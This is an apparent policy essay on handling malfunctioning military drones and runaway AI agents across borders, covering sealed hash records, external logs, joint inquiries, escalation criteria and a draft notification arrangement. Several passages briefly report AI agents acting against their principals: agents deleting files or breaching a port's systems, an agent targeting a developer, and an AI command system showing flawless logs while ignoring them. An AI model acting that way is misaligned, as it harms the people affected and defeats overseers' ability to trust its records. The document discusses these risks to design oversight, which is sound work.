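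The other inquiry concerned four drones that carried explosives into Finland in the spring of 2026. Finnish investigators concluded that all four were Ukrainian and had strayed in by accident, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Фінляндії завершили розслідування щодо українських дронів на їхній території* (2026). They finished in September, several months later. Finland could wait because nobody there seriously suspected Ukraine of attacking it. With three soldiers dead, State B's government would probably have only days to decide on its response.

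An inquiry into State A's drone may be able to tell from the wreck whether the radio failed before the crash and whether anyone had armed the missile. The onboard memory may contain the route the crew loaded before take-off, the software version and the last command the drone received. State A's ground station should have a log of the commands its operators sent. Maintenance records may show that the same part failed the month before.

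Evidence about the software may be harder to agree on. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that governments traditionally resolve misunderstandings by discussing the evidence until they agree on an explanation. But AI models fail in ways that are hard to explain simply, and a state that can neither explain a failure nor promise that it will not recur loses its rival's trust. They contrast this with a 1987 nuclear treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside; no comparable method exists for inspecting the inside of a neural network.

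State A may not have to explain why the software turned left, although it would have a serious problem if that were required. It needs to show that nobody ordered the turn, and to ground every aircraft with the same software until it understands the fault.

Even the owner of a software agent may be unsure what kind of failure has occurred. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes how hard it is to tell whether an agent that deleted files was pursuing its own goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The researchers told their classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. State B would see both cases as malfunctions, because State A wanted neither, but an agent with its own goals is more likely to try again.

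### Sealed records of human control

State A could prepare much better evidence before anything goes wrong. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way of doing this for a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets by themselves. They considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, since adding one might take only a new program. Inspectors would instead check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. The treaty would also require national laws against banned weapons, the registration of remotely operated ones, and an international body to hold consultations and inquiries. The record-keeping would work like this:

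1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might sit in physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The state keeps the part of the recording that runs up to and includes the order to attack.
3. A device attached to the console computes a *hash* of that recording and stores it with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study.
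4. A second glass box, on the weapon, records the time of any launch and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes.
6. If an attack later looks suspicious, the inspectors ask the state for the original recording and compute its hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since. The console's time must also be earlier than the weapon's, or the order could not have caused the shot.

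A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula produces from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, so the inspectors' archive would be useless to a spy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a hash can prove that a file existed in a certain form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since without detection, though it can't prove that the file was true to begin with.

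A state can also reveal part of a sealed record. State A could divide its record of the 400 seconds before the crossing into 400 pieces, hash each one and then hash the list of hashes. Later it could show inspectors ten of the pieces and only the hashes of the other 390, and the inspectors could confirm that the ten belonged to the original record. State A must mix a different secret random number into each piece before hashing it. Otherwise State B could guess that a hidden piece contained "no command", hash the guess and compare the result with the hash it was given.

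*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) takes this further with a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of sealed entries recording its movements and maintenance. The other side can occasionally challenge the owner to open entries. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so it stays secure as long as either one is secure. It also uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a hidden record obeys a rule without revealing the record. State A could in principle use such proofs to show that no command in its log contained a destination beyond the line, while keeping its patrol routes secret. Perry and colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

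Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme, which they described as initial thinking, to show that a person gave an order. It is much weaker at showing that nobody did, which is what State A needs. If the drone fires and its glass box contains no matching message from the console, the order did not come through that console, but State A could have used another one. If the drone crosses the line without firing, the scheme seals nothing, because it records only attacks. To show a malfunction, State A would have to seal the whole control log and the route that the crew loaded before take-off.

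### Genuine records that leave something out

An authentic log can still omit the entry that matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a company whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every test and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, recorded four from the same account. Zhao proves that if only the audited party writes the records, an auditor can't use them to confirm that nothing improper happened, because that party could have left out the offending event and the records would look the same.

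*Hearsay* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, applies a similar standard. It does not count a log as independently checkable if only the system that wrote it signed it. In an experiment that Zhao cites, hash-chaining such a log revealed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted, while a log kept outside the system revealed all 28.

So State A needs a record kept by someone else to support its claim. A satellite company that relays the control link could keep one, and State B can make another with its own receivers. Even if State B can't decode State A's signals, a burst of radio traffic to the drone just before it turned would undermine State A's claim that the link was dead. Receivers would not detect a route that someone loaded on the ground, as the angry lieutenant did in an earlier example, so an outside body would need to receive a hash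 of the route before take-off.

Zhao's method would also suit a joint commission. The parties first agree on an exact claim, such as "no operator in State A ordered this aircraft to leave its patrol area between 14.00 and 14.07". They then name the records that would settle it and who writes each one. The commission can answer that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One genuine order to leave the area is enough to contradict the claim, whereas support requires a complete record of every channel. If a fire destroyed the ground station's log, the commission should answer "undecidable" and name the missing record rather than treat its absence as evidence of guilt. Zhao developed the method for company software and has not tested it. Even perfect records would not show what anyone intended.

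Perry responds to the problem of false records by arguing that keeping them alongside the real ones is dangerous. A state that falsifies its own warhead inventory may lose track of a warhead, and foreign satellites may notice the mismatch. This argument is fairly persuasive for a permanent inventory, but less so for the records of seven minutes of one drone's flight, which an air force could falsify without confusing itself.

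Hacking can make accurate records misleading. If a third party steals an operator's key and sends the drone over the line, State A's log will contain a valid order, and the sealed record will contradict the government's truthful denial. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may make it easier to stage an attack in someone else's name and may leave fewer traces of the people responsible. But AI may also speed up the analysis of such traces, and an attacker's AI system may behave in recognisable ways, so the net effect is unclear.

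An AI system could also produce the misleading record itself. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays flawless authentication logs while its reasoning ignores them. An autonomous system should therefore never write the only log of its own behaviour.

The outside interference might have come from State B. If its jammers pushed the drone off course, the decisive evidence is in State B's logs, and an inquiry that examined only State A's evidence would wrongly conclude that the drone's radio had failed.

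### Joint inquiries and unwelcome inspectors

In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, having mistaken them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died. Britain prepared for war, but the two governments sent the dispute to a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The commission reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there and that the firing was unjustified, but that these findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's humanity. Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation.

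The fleet's mistake was human, and the commission relied largely on witnesses, which a drone does not have. But the commission addressed the same question State B faces, whether a great power's embarrassing explanation is true, and its neutral members made the answer easier for both sides to accept. It also gave the two governments an alternative to fighting. In 2022, India refused a joint investigation after its missile landed in Pakistan, so Pakistan had only India's word about the cause.

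States refuse joint inquiries partly because of what inspectors could learn. CNAS describes China as especially wary. Chinese officials and experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side, and some believe that the United States misused arms-control inspections to pry open Soviet society. China generally wants trust before verification, whereas Western governments more often hope that verification will build trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, so it might accept a commission with neutral members, like the one in 1904, more readily than a visit by American engineers.

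Recent work on AI treaties helps only a little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and groups them into six layers of similar mechanisms. It focuses on whether large-scale AI development and use comply with agreed rules, which mostly means checking data centres, not the computers aboard patrol drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a more applicable conclusion, that physical inspection can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. If nobody can build a trustworthy verification device in time, State A can let State B's engineers stand in the hangar while technicians copy the memory of an identical drone.

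*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes tests for when an AI incident deserves an international response, but it excludes military AI. One of its ten trial cases, an operation linked to Russian military intelligence, came to light through intelligence analysis, journalism and independent audits of the media rather than data from the AI system. State B will probably also trust its own radar and intelligence more than any file State A hands over.

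### Cover for deliberate probes

If State B accepts claims of malfunction, State A can test State B's defences and apologise each time. After a drone entered Lithuania on 15 September 2026, Lrytas' *Neidentifikuoti dangaus taikiniai* (2026) described fears that such flights might be provocations, spying or tests of how fast neighbouring air defences react, and called these fears entirely realistic in the region. State A can run such a test cheaply with a drone, and it faces fewer consequences if State B believes its excuse.

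If State B accepts State A's claim that its drone malfunctioned, it can still shoot the drone down, keep the wreck and demand compensation. It gives up only retaliation, which it could seldom justify for one unarmed drone anyway. It also doesn't have to reveal anything new to State A, because it can use the same radar and missile battery against every drone reported to have strayed.

Repeated incidents also help expose a state that lies about malfunctions. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, argues that reputations for honesty make diplomacy work between rivals, since a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, in the near future. State B may have reason to suspect State A even if it cannot disprove any single excuse. Suppose that genuine faults would send one drone a year over the line on average, and that a state that also sends probes would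 average five crossings a year. Four crossings in a year would then be about 11 times as likely if State A were probing as if it had only genuine faults. If State B had initially put the chance that State A was probing at 20%, it should now put it at about 74%.

These figures are also invented, and the method works only if State B knows how often State A's drones fail. Routine reports of every lost link would give State B that rate. An honest state with poor maintenance would also come under suspicion. That is unfair, but it gives the state a good reason to ground the aircraft.

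Reputation is a much weaker safeguard against a state that plans to lie only once, because a government preparing a surprise attack will not care whether anyone believes its malfunction reports next year. A state that expects to be stronger later also has reason to behave well now whatever its aims, according to Yoder's analysis of rising powers. State A could report its faults honestly for years and then use the trust it had earned to get an armed drone across the line. State B should therefore keep its missiles ready for the drone however good State A's record is.

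## A notification and cooperation arrangement, clause by clause

State B can keep its missiles ready and still agree with State A beforehand on what each side will do when an autonomous system malfunctions. Published proposals cover some parts of such an agreement. CNAS's autonomous incidents agreement includes rules for encounters, notice of deployments and consultation between militaries. Shoker and colleagues' 2023 workshop proposed sharing incident reports and creating a response body like national computer emergency teams. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, records a suggestion at a workshop of government delegates for incident reporting or "some form of mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing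 AI incident escalation*, used ten cases to test a set of criteria for which incidents deserve a call.

These are outlines, not draft agreements. The arrangement in the table combines them with older treaties and fills the gaps with invented terms.

| Clause | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | State A calls when it has lost control of a system that could reach State B within 15 minutes | Gomez and colleagues' loss-of-control criterion, extended to military systems; the 15 minutes are invented |
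| First message | System, position, armament, intended stopping act, request | Puscas's signalling mechanism, in the numbered format of the US–Russian notification centres |
| Deadlines | A call within 30 seconds of the trigger, a written account within a day, the cause later | Invented, except that the short first report follows the 1986 nuclear accident convention |
| Consent in advance | Each state permits a few defined acts in a strip 2 km deep on each side of the line | Invented |
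| Right to destroy | State B may shoot the system down, and State A will not treat this as an attack | Invented |
| No admission | A report neither admits nor excuses a breach of law | Invented, on the model of no-blame air accident investigations |
| Wreckage and compensation | State B returns the wreck after a joint inspection; State A pays for damage without proof of fault | The return of equipment adapts the 1989 US–Soviet agreement; the rest is invented |
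| Ceasefire | A reported malfunction doesn't end the ceasefire while a joint commission examines it | Invented |
| Software agents | The developer warns the host state, which removes the agent | Shoker and colleagues' response body, plus the 1986 convention's coverage of private accidents |

### Which failures justify a call

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes them in order:

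1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military AI, put it out of scope?
3. Is it one of a few kinds that need an immediate response even before anyone suffers harm? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer.
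4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has the harm become severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did it nearly cause harm through a flaw that other systems share?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends other countries an alert, or discards it. For each of the ten cases, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. They also varied some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

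Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well on harm that builds up over time. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour, and this met the criteria only when the assessors counted the images together. The three discarded cases were an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the Israeli military's AI targeting systems, which fell under the military exclusion.

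The same exclusion would rule out State A's drone at the second question, so the two states would have to drop that exclusion. The drone would then go straight to escalation at the third question. That question is the most useful part to borrow, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, and under a similar rule State A would call only after the crash.

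Gomez and colleagues consider reporting before harm justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. State A's drone meets the first and third conditions but probably not the second, because many lost links recover. State A should call anyway, since an unnecessary call does little damage.

The criteria leave out intent because people handling a new incident can rarely establish it. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require governments to report certain outbreaks whether or not somebody caused them on purpose. State A should therefore have to call even if it suspects that a hacker or one of its own officers caused the incident.

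This study is modest evidence for a military arrangement. The researchers both designed the criteria and judged the ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. In their one case of an out-of-control agent, the agent publicly targeted a software developer who had rejected its code. That case produced only an alert, perhaps because nobody had identified the agent's operator.

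A trigger that is too sensitive would swamp State B with calls, and some participants in Shoker and colleagues' workshop worried about information overload. Suppose State A's patrols lose a link near the line five times a day. If State A called each time, State B's officers would take 1,825 calls a year, perhaps one of them about a drone that crossed. Suppose instead that State A calls only when the link has been dead for 30 seconds and the drone is heading for the line. If one failure in 20 meets that test, the officers would take about 91 calls a year. At roughly one call every four days, they would stay in practice and still pay attention to each call.

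State A can list the other failures and send the list at the end of each shift. Banks monitor fraud losses similarly, responding when losses exceed an agreed level, and Gomez and colleagues want developers to monitor continuing harms in the same way. If the number of lost links doubled in two weeks, the two air forces could discuss it before any drone crossed.

### The first message and its deadlines

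The first message would use the numbered form for the two air-defence centres, with a few additions. State A would name the type of drone and say whether any of its weapons are nuclear. It would give the time and direction of the fighter's attack and ask State B to leave the fighter alone. It would also ask State B to shoot down the drone if it comes within 2 km of the line, rather than wait for it to cross.

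The form should leave out the cause of the malfunction. State A will seldom know it in the first minute, and naming it could help an enemy. If State B had been jamming, for example, "lost link" would confirm that its jammer worked. Even without a cause, the notice reveals that nobody is steering the drone, but this gives away little because State B's radar will show it flying straight towards the line anyway.

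State A could disclose some weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, argue that a state may be more credible when it blames an accident on a weakness it has already disclosed. They were writing about published documents on AI models, but State A could do something similar for a drone by announcing that this type may hold its course for up to ten minutes after losing its link. The announcement should describe only what State B could see from outside, because technical detail would help a saboteur.

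The 30-second deadline should start when State A's console records the failure, not when an officer notices it. Otherwise, a state could excuse any delay by saying nobody was looking. State B should answer within 15 seconds, and State A should then send an update every minute until the danger has passed. State A would send a written account within a day and an explanation of the cause, with the sealed records, within 30 days.

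A late call should keep most of the benefits of one made on time. If State A lost all its protection under the arrangement for missing the deadline by ten seconds, an officer who was already late would have little reason to call.

### Consent in advance and the right to shoot

Nobody can ask a minister for consent while the drone is in the air, so the two governments would grant three narrow permissions when they signed the arrangement:

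- A fighter that State A has reported, and whose report State B has acknowledged, may cross the line by up to 2 km while it turns away. It may not fire there.
- State B may fire at the reported drone over the last 2 km of State A's territory.
- Wreckage may fall anywhere in the strip.

The second permission lets State B shoot the drone down 40 seconds before it arrives. The debris could travel about 1.2 km, so it would probably land on State A's side rather than on one of State B's villages.

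The first lets State A order the attack as late as 3 minutes 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes 56 seconds, because the fighter could catch the drone 2 km short of the line and overrun the line by 1.7 km while turning. But the fighter would then spend about half a minute over State B just as State B was aiming missiles at the drone. State A should keep the extra 34 seconds in reserve in case the pilot misjudges the turn.

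State A could abuse this consent by inventing a malfunction to get an armed fighter across the line. It would gain very little, because a jet 2 km inside State B is hardly more dangerous than one 2 km outside, which can already fire missiles across the line. The bigger problem for State B is that its gunners would hold their fire for several seconds on a jet they might otherwise have shot at. The permission should therefore cover one fighter at a time and end if the jet fires over State B, stops turning or goes beyond 2 km. State B could abuse its own permission by shooting at the fighter and claiming that the missile had locked onto the wrong target. State A can reduce that risk by getting the fighter out of the strip before State B fires.

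Either state should be able to suspend these permissions in a crisis, as long as it tells the other first. They would not cover jamming, sending a recovery team or accessing the other state's computers.

State B's right to destroy the drone should not depend on State A's call. If it did, a state could protect its drone by not reporting it. State A would promise not to treat the shot as an attack or retaliate for it, whether or not it had called. It would also have to program its armed systems not to return fire after losing their link. None of this would apply to an aircraft with people on board.

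### Liability, wreckage and the ceasefire

International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, because people report more when a report doesn't incriminate them. The liability clause applies the same principle to governments, so State A's call would neither count as an admission of fault nor excuse State A. State A should also promise not to punish its own officers for an honest report.

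State A would pay compensation, regardless of fault, for deaths, injuries and damage caused by the drone, its weapons or its wreckage, even if State B's missile brought the drone down. This would give State A less reason to hide a design flaw, because admitting it would not increase the amount owed. The commission could reduce the payment if State B's jamming had caused the failure.

State B would guard the wreck, make its weapons safe, open it jointly with State A's engineers within ten days and return it within 60 days. State A should assume that State B will study everything in the meantime. Governments may object that giving notice helps State B capture the drone. This objection has some merit for a small drone that falls in a forest, where State B might never have found it without notice, but State B would recover a large drone that appeared on its radar anyway.

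Only a state that gave notice would have a right to get its wreck back. That makes the rule partly *self-enforcing* in CNAS's sense, because a state that gave no notice would hurt itself.

The ceasefire clause would likewise protect only a state that gave notice. It reuses the malfunction clause from the earlier ceasefire example, with a 72-hour deadline for the joint commission's report. The protection should end if the same fault recurs. Gomez and colleagues' fourth question, which treats incidents with the same cause as one larger incident, suggests a way to do this. If a third drone with the same software strayed within 90 days, State A would have to ground that type or lose the protection. The clause can't remove State B's right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

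### The drone's 6 minutes 40 seconds under the arrangement

State A's drone again loses its link 20 km from the line and heads for State B at 180 km/h. A fighter is 30 km behind it when State A gives the order to attack the drone.

| Time | Distance to the line | If State B answers | If State B does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 20 km | The link fails and the drone turns | The link fails and the drone turns |
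| 0:30 | 18.5 km | State A's console sounds an alarm | State A's console sounds an alarm |
| 1:00 | 17 km | State A calls | State A calls |
| 1:15 | 16.25 km | State B picks up, and the officers exchange code words | State A starts reading the form on the emergency frequency and sends written notice to State B's capital |
| 1:30 | 15.5 km | State A starts reading the form | State A orders the fighter to attack |
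| 2:00 | 14 km | State A orders the fighter to attack; State B reads the form back | State A repeats the form on the emergency frequency |
| 3:00 | 11 km | State B's missile officer has the form and follows both aircraft | The fighter is 12 km behind the drone |
| 4:00 | 8 km | The fighter is 6 km behind the drone; State A sends an update | The fighter destroys the drone |
| 4:30 | 6.5 km | The fighter destroys the drone | State A broadcasts that the drone is down and the fighter is leaving |
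| 5:00 | – | State A confirms the result | State A keeps trying to call |

If State B answers and the missile misses, the fighter has almost a minute to try again before it must turn away. State A then reports that the fighter is leaving. At six minutes the drone enters the last 2 km, and State B's missile officer, who has known about it for three minutes, can fire. State A should make the same report if it has only stopped the engine, because the drone could still glide across the line.

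If State B doesn't answer the report, State A should destroy its drone 30 seconds earlier, so that the chase ends 8 km from the line instead of 6.5 km. This is safer because State B may be watching without any explanation, but it means destroying a few drones that would have recovered. The fighter is also not allowed to cross the line, because State B has not acknowledged the report.

If every missile misses, State A is not allowed to follow the drone across the border. It can only keep sending recall commands and broadcasting the drone's position, and State B's gunners will have to decide for themselves whether to fire. If the written notice takes ten minutes to reach someone in the capital who can act on it, the drone will already be about 14 km inside State B.

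State A should keep its full protection under the ceasefire clause if its records show that it called and broadcast the form on time. Otherwise, a government that wanted to end the ceasefire could do so by not answering the telephone. State B's telephone records would show whether the line had rung.

### A version for software agents

The European think tank interface says unintended escalation can happen easily online because incidents are hard to attribute and third parties can stage them. It recommends notification and information-sharing to reduce the danger. But the clauses written for the drone need changes before they suit software, because there is no physical strip in which to grant consent, the developer may be a private company, and only the host state can safely disconnect the machines.

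Suppose a firm in State A discovers at 9 a.m. that its agent has entered the computers of a port in State B. By 10 a.m. the firm must send the same message to the computer emergency teams of both countries. The message lists the files and accounts that identify the agent, the machines the agent has reached, what it can do, and what the firm has already switched off. It also asks the port to disconnect those machines. State B decides whether to disconnect them and whether to invite the firm's engineers. If State B's team doesn't reply, the firm calls the port directly, but neither the firm nor State A's government may break in to remove the agent.

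One hour seems reasonable for ports, hospitals, power grids and government systems, and a day for everything else. The period has to start when the firm finds evidence of the entry, since a console alarm may not sound. State A should also require firms to review their agents' logs, because a firm could otherwise avoid the duty by not looking.

Gomez and colleagues give a good reason to make such reports compulsory: developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. Failed attempts are harder to handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discusses both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. A sensible rule would require firms to report every successful entry at once and to list failed attempts on government systems weekly. Firms could report other near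 misses voluntarily and in confidence.

Shoker and colleagues' workshop did not settle what should count as an incident, why firms would take part, or how they could protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries protect sensitive information by removing names from reports, using trusted intermediaries and signing confidentiality agreements. The workshop left cyber risks out of its scope, so using its response body for runaway agents extends the idea beyond what the workshop covered.

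Firms might start such an arrangement without governments. Puscas notes that when states could not agree on how to implement confidence-building measures in space, companies began to define good practice themselves to protect their investments.

The clause will work least well for a state's spying software. If State A's intelligence service loses control of a software agent in the port, reporting it would mean admitting the spying, so the service will probably stay silent. The arrangement could let the service send State B's emergency team an anonymous description of the agent. This would not build trust between the two governments, but the port could still remove the agent.

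### Treaty, political commitment or declaration

A treaty would suit the clauses on consent and compensation best, because State B would want to know that State A was bound to pay. But treaties take years and can still lapse, as New START did in February 2026, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

Two governments can agree on a political commitment much faster, and in the United States it needs no approval from Congress. But as Shoker and colleagues point out, a state can revoke it to protest against a rival's behaviour, so State A could lose the arrangement when a stray drone would be most dangerous.

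A unilateral declaration needs nobody else's agreement. CNAS compares it to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. Such a declaration can also be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests had created a legal obligation. A careful government would therefore have its lawyers review the declaration before issuing it.

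| Form | Which clauses it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All of them | Slow to negotiate and ratify |
| Political commitment | All of them, though State B might doubt the promise to pay | Either side can drop it in a quarrel |
| Declaration by State A | Its own calls, its drones' behaviour, its promise not to retaliate, and payment | It cannot grant State B's consent or make State B answer |

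Governments seem more willing to talk than to build new institutions. At UNIDIR's workshop in May 2024, delegates scored possible measures from 1 to 4. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for expected impact, according to Puscas. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored 3.0 and 3.2, and a new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI scored only 2.5 and 2.7. The delegates represented only a selection of states and did not score incident reporting separately, so the scores are only a rough guide. Even an agreed reporting system can fail because states don't use it. Few states regularly submit the forms on biological research that they have agreed to exchange, mainly because they are unwilling.

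The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had produced no binding rules by late 2026. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of an agreement, and more than 70 states now accept that work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats the vote as a sign of broad support for controls. A Peruvian ambassador had just proposed that states finish a draft treaty by 2028.

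The members met in Geneva in November and failed to open treaty negotiations. According to Løvold's critical account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" replaced it at about 3.30 on the last morning. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The United States had preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, while 98 states supported binding rules or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward".

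Even a successful treaty might not help State A much, because the Geneva talks mainly concern which weapons states may use and how much human control they require. Confidence-building measures had been mostly a side issue there when Puscas wrote in 2024. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, recommends looking to such measures while the global talks are deadlocked. For two neighbours, that means starting with their own air forces. The United States and China could also adopt the form and the deadlines for the alert channel they agreed on in September 2026, since neither government has published any.

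State A could declare its own part of the arrangement immediately, agree on the form and the telephone line with State B as a political commitment, and leave the 2 km strip and compensation for a treaty. If State B refuses to sign anything, State A can still publish the form in State B's language, call whenever a drone strays, and promise not to retaliate if State B shoots the drone down. State A would not have permission to overrun the boundary, so it would still have to send the fighter by the 2 minute 56 second mark.
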